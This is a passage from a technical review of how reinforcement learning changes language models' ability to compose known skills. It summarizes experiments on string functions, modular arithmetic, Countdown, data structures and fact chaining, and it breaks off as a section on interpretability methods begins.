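which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. With p = 0.4, the ratio is 1.33, and training on large enough batches ends with the model always right. With p = 0.3, it is 0.86, so training makes the right digit rarer until the model always writes 2. Its success rate still rises during this time, from 33.5 percent to 50 percent. Someone watching only the reward would see steady improvement while the correct solution disappeared.

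The right first step is unlikely to earn this model a reward because the model will probably get the second step wrong. The model already has the primitives it needs, since it can write either digit. So reinforcement learning's failure to produce a composition is not, by itself, evidence that the composition needed a new mechanism.

### Does training really leave the skills fixed?

All of this assumes that training only moves probability among tasks. Barzilai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the assumption. If training changes the weights only a little, from θ₀ to θ, the model's outputs are approximately

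f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f_θ₀(x) describes how each output would respond to a small change in each weight of the original model. These responses act as fixed features, and training only changes how the model combines them. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

The approximation seems to be good for many models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared published models with their linear approximations in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on written solutions. Internal activations also drifted much less under reinforcement learning. Part of this may just reflect how little these models changed, since any approximation centred on the original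 model will look accurate if training barely alters its probabilities.

The approximation got worse when Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for a long time on only the hard problems from a mathematics dataset. The model gradually solved more of the problems on which the base model had scored zero, and forgot easier ones. This suggests that the case for fixed features is weakest where reinforcement learning takes a model furthest beyond what it could do before, though it doesn't prove that new features produced the new solutions.

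Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights move in nearly a straight line during training. The line accounts for over 70 percent of the variation in their values over time, and later updates mostly continue in directions that earlier ones set. This does not show that the features stay fixed, because a straight path can still lead far enough from the starting point for them to change. The paths stayed nearly straight even for weights that changed by more than 5 percent, and after a tenfold increase in the learning rate, so small updates were not the main cause. The researchers attribute the straightness largely to noise in the reward, which drowns out all but the most frequent patterns. Adding artificial noise to supervised training made its path straighter too, though still less straight than in reinforcement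 learning.

Even a perfect linear approximation would not establish the selection premise, because the features can stay fixed while the model gets better at a primitive. Suppose a language model asked to remove repeated characters from "aabb" writes "ab" 70 percent of the time and "aab" otherwise. A small change in the weights could raise the 70 percent to 95 while every feature in the formula stayed the same. We would ordinarily say that the model had become better at the primitive. But Barzilai and colleagues' theoretical model doesn't distinguish between selecting a primitive and executing it, because every task in it is deterministic. In that framework, we could describe the change only as the language model selecting "remove repeats correctly" over "remove repeats incorrectly" more often.

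Splitting the linear approximation into components gives terms of the right general form, but going from features to tasks requires each component to correspond to a recognizable skill, and nothing guarantees that it does. The weight on each component also depends on the whole text, whereas in the simplified model it depends only on the step number.

### Learning one rule for every step

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer without relying on fixed tasks, and let the reward change its attention and output weights directly. The prompt lists the arrows in two separate chains of points, in any order, and then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write other points first, and its answer ends when it writes the last point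 of either chain, so a blind guess is right half the time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task for every chain length in a single forward pass.

At each step the model can move forward along its chain, move backward, or switch to the other chain. The reward depends only on where it finishes, so a model that mostly moved backward but never left the right chain would still eventually reach the correct end and earn an almost perfect reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that training leads the model to move forward one point at a time, as long as enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The learned rule then works from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. Without these short problems, even exponentially long training leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

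The task-advantage ratio may explain why short problems help so much. When the starting point is one arrow from the end, a forward move wins immediately, so its advantage is large. When it is 50 arrows away, the value of the first move depends on 49 others, as in the ten-step example. The network can apply what it learns on short problems to long ones because the same weights choose every move. In Barzilai and colleagues' model, by contrast, each step has its own parameters, so learning to choose well at step 1 does not improve the choice at step 2.

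This proof assumes linear attention and other simplifications, and it requires the network to start with slight competence that training can amplify. It also doesn't settle whether the network gains a primitive. Training could be described as building the operation "follow the arrow" or as selecting forward moves over the two alternatives.

### Matching strategies to problems

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested selection on a larger scale, where the model must choose between whole ways of solving a problem. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so the model could not rely on familiar sums. In ordinary digits, an evaluation problem might be to start with 7, add 3, and multiply by 4. The result is 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The matching inversion problem gives the result 7 and asks for the starting number.

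A model can solve either kind of problem by forward or backward reasoning. For the inversion problem, backward reasoning undoes one operation at a time:

1. Undo the multiplication by 4. Since 4 × 3 is 1 modulo 11, this means multiplying by 3, and 7 × 3 = 21 is 10.
2. Undo the addition of 3. The answer is 10 − 3 = 7.

Forward reasoning instead applies the operations to an unknown x to get 4x + 12, then solves the equation. Each strategy suits one kind of problem and is awkward for the other.

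The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,048 written solutions to problems with two to five operations. One version saw only forward solutions, one only backward solutions, and one a random mixture. All three then solved about 80 percent of problems of this length. Next, the researchers trained them with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, with a reward for the final answer. For comparison, they gave other copies the same reinforcement learning on problems with two to five operations. The table gives the percentage of problems with six to nine operations that each version solved on one attempt.

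| Strategies taught | Problem | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |

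Across both kinds of problem, models with only the backward strategy levelled off at around 50 percent and those with only the forward strategy at around 60 percent, while models with both reached at least 95 percent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this mainly to strategy selection, in which the model learns during training to use the strategy that suits each kind of problem. When evaluation problems made up 75 or 90 percent of the training problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match. A style of reasoning can therefore become more common as a by-product of selection.

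The single-strategy models give a rough estimate of the task-advantage ratio. Forward reasoning succeeds about eight times as often as backward reasoning on long evaluation problems (97.1 against 11.9 percent), while backward reasoning succeeds almost four times as often on inversion problems (38.9 against 10.7 percent). Selection involved a single large choice with clear advantages, so it makes sense that it was complete after only about 40 updates.

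But the model's choice has to depend on the kind of problem. Forward reasoning works better on average across both kinds, so a rule that ignored the kind would settle on forward reasoning everywhere and stay near 60 percent. The simplified rule of Barzilai and colleagues depends only on the step number, so it could do no better with these two strategies as its tasks. Some real runs may have got stuck in a similar way. With a learning rate five times higher, three out of four configurations of the mixed model ended between 51 and 54 percent, about what a single strategy would achieve.

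Selection can't explain the rise from 38.9 to 96.0 percent on inversion problems, because that model had learned only backward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this "strategy improvement". It was slower than selection and appeared only when the training problems were longer than those in the supervised examples.

An improvement in strategy could still fit the selection premise, because a strategy consists of many primitives and the choices between them, and the improvement could be in those choices. If the early failures came from arithmetic mistakes at a constant rate, each step would have to be right about 88 percent of the time to give 38.9 percent on the long problems. The same model would then have solved only about 65 percent of the short inversion problems, yet it solved nearly all of them. So the difficulty seems to come from length itself. The model may lose its place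 in a longer list of operations or stop too soon, and both are failures to select the right next step or fetch the right input. Confirming that the improvement is in selection would require measuring each step separately.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried chains of evaluation and inversion problems, in which each problem used the result of the one before. When the supervised examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the ability to chains of three to five. When they included only single problems, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model had the skills for each part. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results on string functions, where reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they had learned separately.

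### When no complete solution ever appears

Qu offers a possible explanation for such conflicts, based on two properties of the model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, which Qu estimates by pass@k at the largest k that the compute budget allows. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out the necessary operations on their own. Qu measures the accuracy of each operation and takes the lowest, because one unreliable operation can spoil the whole solution.

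The experiment used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem needed two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single operations and combinations. Each version then received the same 150 GRPO updates, repeated with three random seeds. The reward was stricter than usual because a program checked every intermediate result as well as the answer. The table shows pass@1 in percent on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

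| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

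The two Qwen models trained on F and G separately had near-perfect primitive coverage but gained nothing from reinforcement learning. A model that chose at random between F, G and stopping would solve a two-operation problem about once in 27 attempts. These models had no successes in 64 attempts per problem, so they were much worse than random at combining what they knew. Supervised training on single operations may have taught them to stop after one. Real models therefore don't necessarily start near the uniform choice in the worked examples, and p₀ can be almost zero even for a step as simple as "continue".

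Gemma was the exception, and a few correct solutions before training were enough for it to improve. It also failed every test problem before reinforcement learning, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. After training on rewards, it solved nearly half of the test problems on the first attempt. A model can therefore fail every problem in a test and still produce correct solutions just often enough for training to find and amplify them.

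These results fit the difficulty that Barzilai and colleagues' formula leaves out. With a check on every step, a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps earns no reward, so any success would clearly show which choices were right. The two Qwen models apparently succeeded too rarely to learn from their successes.

Where training did work, some of the gains are good evidence for the selection premise. After 300 combinations, Qwen2.5-1.5B performed F and G perfectly in isolation, yet reinforcement learning raised its success from 19.2 to 86.8 percent. Better accuracy on F and G probably doesn't explain this gain, unless the model was less reliable at them in the middle of a longer solution. Most of the improvement probably came from choosing the right operation, passing on the right string, and stopping at the right time. But the supervised examples had already given the model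 a start on all three, so reinforcement learning didn't have to teach the selection rule from scratch.

Full-solution support seems to predict the outcome better than primitive coverage does. Qwen2.5-1.5B had similar support after F with 300 combinations (9.3 percent at pass@64) and after F and G with 100 combinations (7.3 percent). The first version failed almost every isolated test of G, while the second passed them all. After reinforcement learning, the first reached 39.9 percent and the second 31.1 percent. Qu therefore doesn't claim that measuring primitive coverage improves a prediction based on support alone.

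## What happens when a model that knows the parts is trained on combinations?

In Qu's experiments, two small models could carry out each operation almost perfectly but learned nothing from rewards on combinations. Yuan and colleagues got a very different result with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their 25 string functions.

### Rewards for pairs of functions

The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned the functions one at a time. Each prompt showed the code of a function and a string of 3 to 10 characters, and the model worked out the output in words. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model had to learn what a name like "func_16" stands for, because it never saw the code again.

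The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final string. One copy of the model was trained on single functions, another on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third on both. These problems used only some of the 25 functions, and the test problems used the rest. Each copy had therefore learned the test functions in the first stage but had never earned a reward for using them.

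Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on pairs and close to zero on longer combinations. Training that included pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three functions from about 5 to 30 percent and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 percent, although the model had never trained on problems of that length. The copy trained only on pairs reached 64 percent on pairs.

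Qu cites this as a result that reweighting alone can't explain. That is right if reweighting means making particular complete solutions more likely, because no solution from the training problems would help with functions those problems left out. But a model can also learn a rule for selecting one step at a time, such as "apply the innermost function that has no result yet". This rule doesn't depend on which functions are involved, so a model that learns it from one group of functions can use it on another. The result is therefore compatible with the selection-only claim, and is evidence that the model learned something general instead of storing a sequence for each pair.

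The starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, which probably explains why training worked here and failed for Qu's two models. It may also explain the failure that Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw when their supervised examples contained only single problems, since their reinforcement learning began with chains of three to five problems. A model that correctly goes on to the next part one time in five would get through a chain of two parts 20 percent of the time but a chain of five only 0.16 percent, so pairs would give it far more successes to learn from.

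Yuan and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. This model solved only 15 percent of the pairs in the test and never more than 2.6 percent of the three-function problems. One possible reason is that several functions often leave a string unchanged, so an answer that skips one can still be correct. For example, one function removes every character that isn't a letter, and another drops the last character only if the length is odd. Rejection fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, doesn't learn from the wrong answers that skipping causes on other strings. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because reinforcement learning also drew new answers for every update, while rejection fine-tuning did so only between rounds, and the learning rates differed by a factor of 20.

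### What a final score hides

Accuracy on long problems can rise for at least three reasons. The model may have learned a better rule for selecting primitives, more reliable primitives, or a new procedure. Suppose first that the model always selects the right primitive, and training only makes each step more accurate. If errors at different steps are independent and the model never corrects them, its success rates are as follows:

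| Steps in the problem | 95% accurate per step | 99% accurate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Over 20 steps, success more than doubles without any change in selection. Over 100 steps, the model seems to gain an ability it lacked before. But as in the earlier five-step example, perfect execution with better selection would give the same numbers. A model could also learn to merge neighbouring steps, as the string-rewriting network of Abdulsalam and colleagues did. It could then finish a 20-step problem in 10 steps and succeed 60 percent of the time at the old accuracy of 95 percent per step. The final score alone therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused an improvement.

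In the string experiment, Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on single functions. A model that applies each function correctly 90 percent of the time, and always selects the right one, should solve 81 percent of two-function problems and 73 percent of three-function problems. The copy trained on single functions solved fewer than 25 percent of the two-function problems and almost none of the longer ones. Errors on single functions therefore can't be the main reason it failed, unless the functions are much harder to apply inside a composition than alone.

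### How the mistakes changed

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify their model's answers to three-function problems. After the first stage, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, for example by applying only one function, and misread how the functions fit together in over a third. Reinforcement learning on single functions and rejection fine-tuning on pairs changed this pattern little. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none of the answers ignored the composition. About 28 percent were correct, and the most common mistake, at 55 percent, was now an error in applying a function.

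One of their sample problems starts with "htoek" and asks the model to remove the vowels, double every character, and then alternate between lower and upper case. The correct steps give "htk", "hhttkk" and "hHtTkK". The sample answers went like this:

- After the first stage, the model only alternated the case and answered "hToEk".
- After practice on single functions, it removed the vowels and alternated the case but skipped the doubling, and answered "hTk".
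- After practice on pairs, it removed the vowels correctly but then doubled the original word. Later in the same answer it went back, doubled "htk" instead, and reached the correct result.

In the third answer, the model made a routing error by giving the right function the wrong input, then repeated the step with the right input. It had known every operation involved since the first stage. This is consistent with a better selection rule, provided that the rule includes fetching the right input and checking earlier steps. The first answer also wrongly attributed the change of case to the name of the doubling function, so an answer that seems to ignore the composition can also contain a failure to recall a primitive.

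The new error pattern suggests that functions are harder to apply inside a composition. It doesn't mean that the model got worse at the functions themselves, because Gemini counted an error in a function only when the structure of the answer was right. If the 55 percent is a share of all answers, then about 83 percent had the right structure, and about a third of those had no error in any function. That implies roughly 70 percent accuracy per function, compared with up to 90 percent for functions on their own. Longer strings may be one cause. The model learned each function on strings of at most 10 characters, but the function that wraps every character in « and » turns 10 characters into 30, and the model then has to apply the next function to the longer string.

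Models also fail to combine operations even when they haven't been trained on the parts. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models by putting worked examples in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word by its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap them". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The models often did only one of the two operations, and more examples of the single operations made this worse. For Llama 13B, average accuracy on the combined tasks fell by 7.5 percentage points as the number of examples of each single operation rose from 2 to 30.

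The models could do the individual operations, which were ordinary ones. The examples seem to have served as cues for which task to do, and a model given more single-operation examples was more likely to treat the problem as a single operation. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote those examples as combined tasks with some steps missing. The weights did not change, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the models used the skills they already had. Training on single skills could have a similar side effect, by teaching a model to stop after one skill.

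### Joining remembered facts with facts in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model can combine recalling a fact from training with reading one in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt says who the editor is, but the model has to recall facts about the partner. They invented biographies with 39 kinds of relation, such as "spouse" and "boss", and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions with the reasoning written out.

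The test had three levels of difficulty. Some questions used a sequence of relations from training but were about different people. Others used familiar relations in a new sequence. The hardest questions included a relation that had never appeared in a training question, though the model could still find the fact in a biography. The table gives accuracy on questions that combine memory with the prompt.

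| Training | Seen sequences | New sequences | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Supervised, separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Separate skills, then rewards on separate skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Separate skills, then rewards on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Supervised, separate skills and combined questions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

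Supervised training on about 181,000 combined questions worked well on familiar sequences but did worse on unseen relations than training on the separate skills alone. The best result on unseen relations came from training on the separate skills first and then using reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. Supervised training on the separate skills and combined questions together came fairly close, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be strictly necessary for this kind of composition. Cheng and colleagues consider the mixed training less realistic, though.

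Models needed both skills before reinforcement learning. Those that had learned only to recall facts, or only to read them from the prompt, still generalized poorly after reinforcement learning on combined questions. Two other models first learned from a small number of combined questions instead, and started reinforcement learning at about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. They barely improved, while the model with both skills nearly doubled its score. This looks like evidence that primitive coverage matters more than it did in Qu's experiments, but the comparison is uncertain because Qu measured support over many attempts, and two models with the same accuracy on a single attempt can differ a lot in how many problems they ever solve.

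The separate skills in this study were already compositions, because questions about remembered facts and questions about the prompt both required chains of two to five facts. Before it saw any combined question, the model had practised chaining facts within each source. It still had to learn to switch between sources partway through a chain, though it could already do this in about a quarter to a third of cases. Training on just 50 combined questions improved its performance significantly, whether by reinforcement learning, ordinary fine-tuning or fine-tuning of a small added set of weights. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to combine the two skills.

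The model's errors also suggest that reinforcement learning improved selection. Cheng and colleagues located the first wrong step in each answer to questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training. Before, 86 percent of these steps required a fact from the prompt, and on average they came about a fifth of the way through the answer. Afterwards, 70 percent required a remembered fact, and they came about 72 percent of the way through. A model trained only to read facts from the prompt gets 98.5 percent of familiar question types right, so difficulty with reading probably didn't cause the early errors. A more plausible cause is that the model was drawing on its memory when the answer was in the prompt. Better selection would remove these errors and leave failures of recall, which matches the change after reinforcement learning.

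Greater reliability on the separate skills is a weaker explanation of the results. If it were the main cause, rewarding the separate skills should have helped too, but the third row of the table shows almost no benefit. This argument assumes that those rewards did make the separate skills more reliable, which we can't tell from the combined scores.

Learning the separate skills first doesn't always give better results either. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the model trained in this order did better on unseen relations (37 against 17 percent). But the model that had supervised training on combined questions before reinforcement learning did better on both seen sequences (84 against 75 percent) and new ones (72 against 59 percent).

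### Practising parts or practising whole tasks

He and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on single operations with reinforcement learning on sequences of operations, using data structures such as arrays, search trees and hash tables. A single-operation problem might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and ask for the result of inserting 4 at position 2, counting from zero. A composed problem might continue from there:

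1. Insert 4 at position 2. Result: [1, 2, 4, 3].
2. Delete the item at position 0. Result: [2, 4, 3].
3. Insert 5 at position 1. Result: [2, 5, 4, 3].

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One copy was trained on single operations and another on sequences, with the same number of updates and a reward for the final answer. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. For a sequence, length meant both the initial size of the data structure and the number of operations.

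Training on single operations improved single operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was smallest when every step was an insertion. It was larger when insertions and deletions alternated at random, and there the copy trained on single operations did little better on sequences than the untrained model. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

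The gap was largest for segment trees, which store summaries of ever smaller parts of a list. To build one, a model splits the list in half, works on each half, and later combines the two results, which it has to fetch from earlier in its text. All versions of the model, including the untrained one, were almost perfect at the individual operations. But the accuracy of the untrained model and the copy that practised single operations soon fell to nearly zero on larger trees. The copy that practised whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply with size. Because the individual operations had almost no room to improve, this gain is good evidence for better selection, and especially for better routing.

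He and colleagues explain the weak transfer from parts to wholes with a bound on the chance of failure in a problem with T steps:

P(failure) ≤ C_T × ε

ε is the model's average error rate on the single-operation training problems. To find C_T, we take each situation that can come up in a correct solution, divide how often it comes up per problem by its share of the single-operation training problems, and use the largest ratio. The bound assumes that the model is equally accurate in a given situation whether it appears alone or inside a longer problem.

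C_T is always at least T. If training covers all situations in exactly the right proportions, the bound is T × ε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that means at most 20 percent failures, compared with 18 percent in the table of independent errors. But suppose every long problem includes a situation that makes up only one in a thousand training problems. C_T is then at least 1,000, so a model with an error rate of 0.1 percent on single operations could fail every long problem.

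Their proof includes a simple case of this, in which the task is to insert the numbers from 1 to T, in order, into an empty list. A model that gets only the last insertion wrong has an error rate of 1/T on the separate insertions, but it fails the whole task every time. The long strings in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may be a practical example of the same problem. Average accuracy on a primitive is weak evidence about composition unless the test inputs resemble the ones that other primitives produce.

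Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier because a sequence begins with a single operation. If a mistake in that first step always ruins the final answer, a model that rarely fails on sequences must also rarely fail on their first steps. A problem with 5 to 10 operations also contains 5 to 10 chances to practise a primitive, so the two copies had the same number of updates but different amounts of practice. Both reasons involve primitives becoming more reliable, so the improvement on single operations is a sign that reinforcement learning on sequences can change more than selection.

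The experiments don't show how much each change contributed to the sequence scores. He and colleagues scored only the final answers, because requiring the model to report its intermediate results in a fixed format lowered accuracy in early tests. For sequences of insertions alone, selection is nearly trivial, and the gain could come from executing insertions more reliably on unfamiliar lists or from keeping track of the latest list over many steps.

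Practice on sequences helped only modestly when a new task required an operation the model hadn't practised, such as splitting points in two dimensions instead of one. Training directly on the new task helped much more. We would expect this if reinforcement learning on compositions improves the use of known operations without supplying missing ones.

The researchers found the same asymmetry in a small test of tool use, in which models wrote calls to software functions. The test's composed problems are compositions only in a weak sense, because they require several independent calls, such as looking up the weather in several cities. The model has to continue after the first call, which is part of selection, but it doesn't have to pass a result from one call to the next.

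### Which solutions come first in Countdown

In Countdown, the model has to find which steps to take, whereas in all the previous tasks the question determines them. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2, it can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The primitives are the four arithmetic operations.

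In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown problems with three and four numbers, without any supervised examples. They classified each expression by its pattern, such as A × B + C. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four, and they made nearly all of them about equally common in the training problems.

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did little better than random guessing, solving 2 percent of problems with three numbers and almost none with four. After training, it solved all the problems with three numbers and 82 percent of those with four. It also solved 36 percent of problems with five numbers and 10 percent with six, although the training included neither.

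To test for new combinations at a familiar length, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could already write them, but it hardly ever did so on problems they would solve, even with many more attempts. This closely matches a change in selection, since training taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

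Patterns of the same length weren't equally hard. The model first learned balanced patterns, which split four numbers into two pairs. It had more trouble when one side of the main operation had three numbers, and the most trouble when that was the right side. An example of such a right-heavy pattern is

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

where the model has to write "8 ÷" before it writes the complicated part that makes this a good start. The next table shows how often a final answer with division as its main operation was correct.

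| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three, then one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One, then three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the last row to a "lookahead bottleneck", in which the model must choose the main operation before it has worked out what follows. Supervised training on the same task led to a different order of learning, so the difficulty of the arithmetic alone doesn't explain the order. The order makes sense for training that depends on rewards, because the first choice in a right-heavy expression is rewarded only if several later choices are also right, so its task-advantage ratio is small.

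Lookahead would matter less if the model worked from the inside out, first writing 8 ÷ 3, then subtracting the result from 3, and assembling the expression at the end. The persistent difficulty therefore suggests that the model often writes whole expressions from left to right and checks them afterwards. In Countdown, then, it seems to propose a combination of operations in one go, relying on whatever knowledge of arithmetic its weights contain, rather than applying each primitive to the previous result as it does in the string tasks.

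Countdown is the least clear case of the selection-only claim. The model could surely add and divide before training, and no test here suggests that these skills had to become more reliable. But most of the difficulty is in knowing that 24 can be reached by dividing 8 by a third. A defender of the claim can call this knowledge part of the selection rule, and a critic can call it a new procedure for finding expressions. The paper describes its results as compatible both with the view that reinforcement learning sharpens old behaviour and with the view that it discovers something new.

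There is weaker evidence of the same preference for balanced structures elsewhere. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes formal mathematical proofs, was trained first on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. Among proofs that split into two parts, the harder part came second in 35 percent of the supervised examples and in 29 percent of the final model's own proofs of the same statements. Part of the difference may have arisen before reinforcement learning, but the version from before that stage isn't public.

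### Does learning to compose in one task help in another?

Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether a model that learns to combine string functions gets better at combining arithmetic operations. None of their models received rewards for Countdown. The table gives accuracy on problems with three numbers.

| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| String functions only | String functions, singly and in pairs | Almost zero |
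| String functions and basic Countdown | None | 17% |
| String functions and basic Countdown | Single string functions | 20% |
| String functions and basic Countdown | String functions, singly and in pairs | 35% |

The model needed the basic skills of the new task, Countdown. When it had them, practice that included pairs of string functions raised its score 15 percentage points more than practice on single functions did. On problems with four numbers, the model that had practiced pairs reached about 6 percent, while the others stayed near zero. Countdown doesn't use the string functions, so neither machinery dedicated to particular ones nor greater reliability in using them could produce this gain. Of the study's results, this one best fits a general change in selection.

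However, the skill that transferred may be broader than composition. After practice on pairs, the model's sample answers are long and repetitive, and it goes back over its steps several times. A habit of continuing and rechecking would also help in Countdown, where a model can keep trying expressions until one works. Comparing the models' answers at equal length would help to distinguish the effect of this habit from that of composition.

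*Composition-RL* (2026) tested this on more ordinary problems, joining pairs of existing problems with checkable answers into longer ones for reinforcement learning. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69 percent accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40 percent after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. As with the string functions, training on combinations of two helped with combinations of three. But the models trained only on single problems already solved many of the chains, so greater reliability could explain more of this improvement than of the one in the string experiment.

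### Is composition a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues argue that learning to combine known skills counts as learning a new skill. They define new skills as reasoning strategies that let a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining what it can already do. Similarly, a person who can steer, brake and change gear still has to learn to drive. The definition draws on psychology research, including John Anderson's 1982 argument that people acquire new cognitive skills by composing old ones and then internalizing the result.

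Their strongest argument against mere reweighting concerns pass@k. If training only made existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. It did catch up on single functions and pairs, but on problems with five functions the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues make a similar argument. Their model that had first learned the separate skills kept its lead over its starting point even at 512 attempts, while a model that began with combined questions lost its lead after about 32. They conclude that reinforcement learning created a mechanism that was functionally absent before.

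But a growing gap doesn't require a new mechanism. Suppose two models execute every function perfectly, but the first chooses the right function 10 percent of the time at each step and the second 40 percent. On five-step problems, a single attempt succeeds 0.001 percent of the time for the first model and about 1 percent for the second, a gap of about one percentage point. With 1,024 attempts, the first model solves about 1 percent of problems and the second solves nearly all of them. The gap has grown to 99 points, although both models can make the right choices and differ only in how often they do. Pass@k counts only complete solutions, and small differences at each step can make a complete solution too rare to find in practice.

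On the selection-only reading of these experiments, supervised training supplied the primitives, and rewards on combinations then taught the model to continue after the first primitive and use each result as the next input. This explains the success on functions that never appeared in reinforcement learning, the sharp fall in structural errors, and the transfer to Countdown. It also fits the finding in three of the studies that practice on the parts alone, even with rewards, did little to improve performance on combinations.

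Yuan and colleagues could accept all of this and still call composition a new skill, since their definition concerns which problems a model can solve. The disagreement is substantive only if the selection-only claim also means that the primitives stayed the same, and the evidence on that point is weaker. The results of He and colleagues suggest that practising sequences can improve the primitives as a by-product. The string experiment doesn't settle the question, because the researchers didn't measure how accurately the model applied each function to the long strings that other functions produce.

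Researchers could measure this fairly simply by giving the model intermediate strings from the three-function problems, naming the function to apply, and comparing its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning on pairs. If accuracy were unchanged, nearly all of the improvement from 5 to 30 percent would have to come from selection. If accuracy had risen from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of getting three functions right in a row would have risen from 12.5 to 34 percent, and more reliable primitives would account for a large part of the improvement.

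## What changes inside a model during reinforcement learning?

The selection-only claim makes a prediction about a model's internals. If reinforcement learning only changes which primitive comes next, the components that carry out each primitive should already exist in the original model and should do the same work after training. Since test scores can't confirm this, researchers compare activations before and after training, and intervene on them to find out what the answers depend on. They mostly use four tools:

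- A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at some layer while the model writes. The right numbers push the model towards a behaviour, such as checking its work.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses each set of activations as a mixture of a few features from a fixed dictionary. People can name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.
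- A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for most of some behaviour.
- Ablation means switching a component off, for example by replacing its output with zeros, and seeing what gets worse. In patching, researchers replace the output with one from a different run.

### A hybrid of a base model and its trained version

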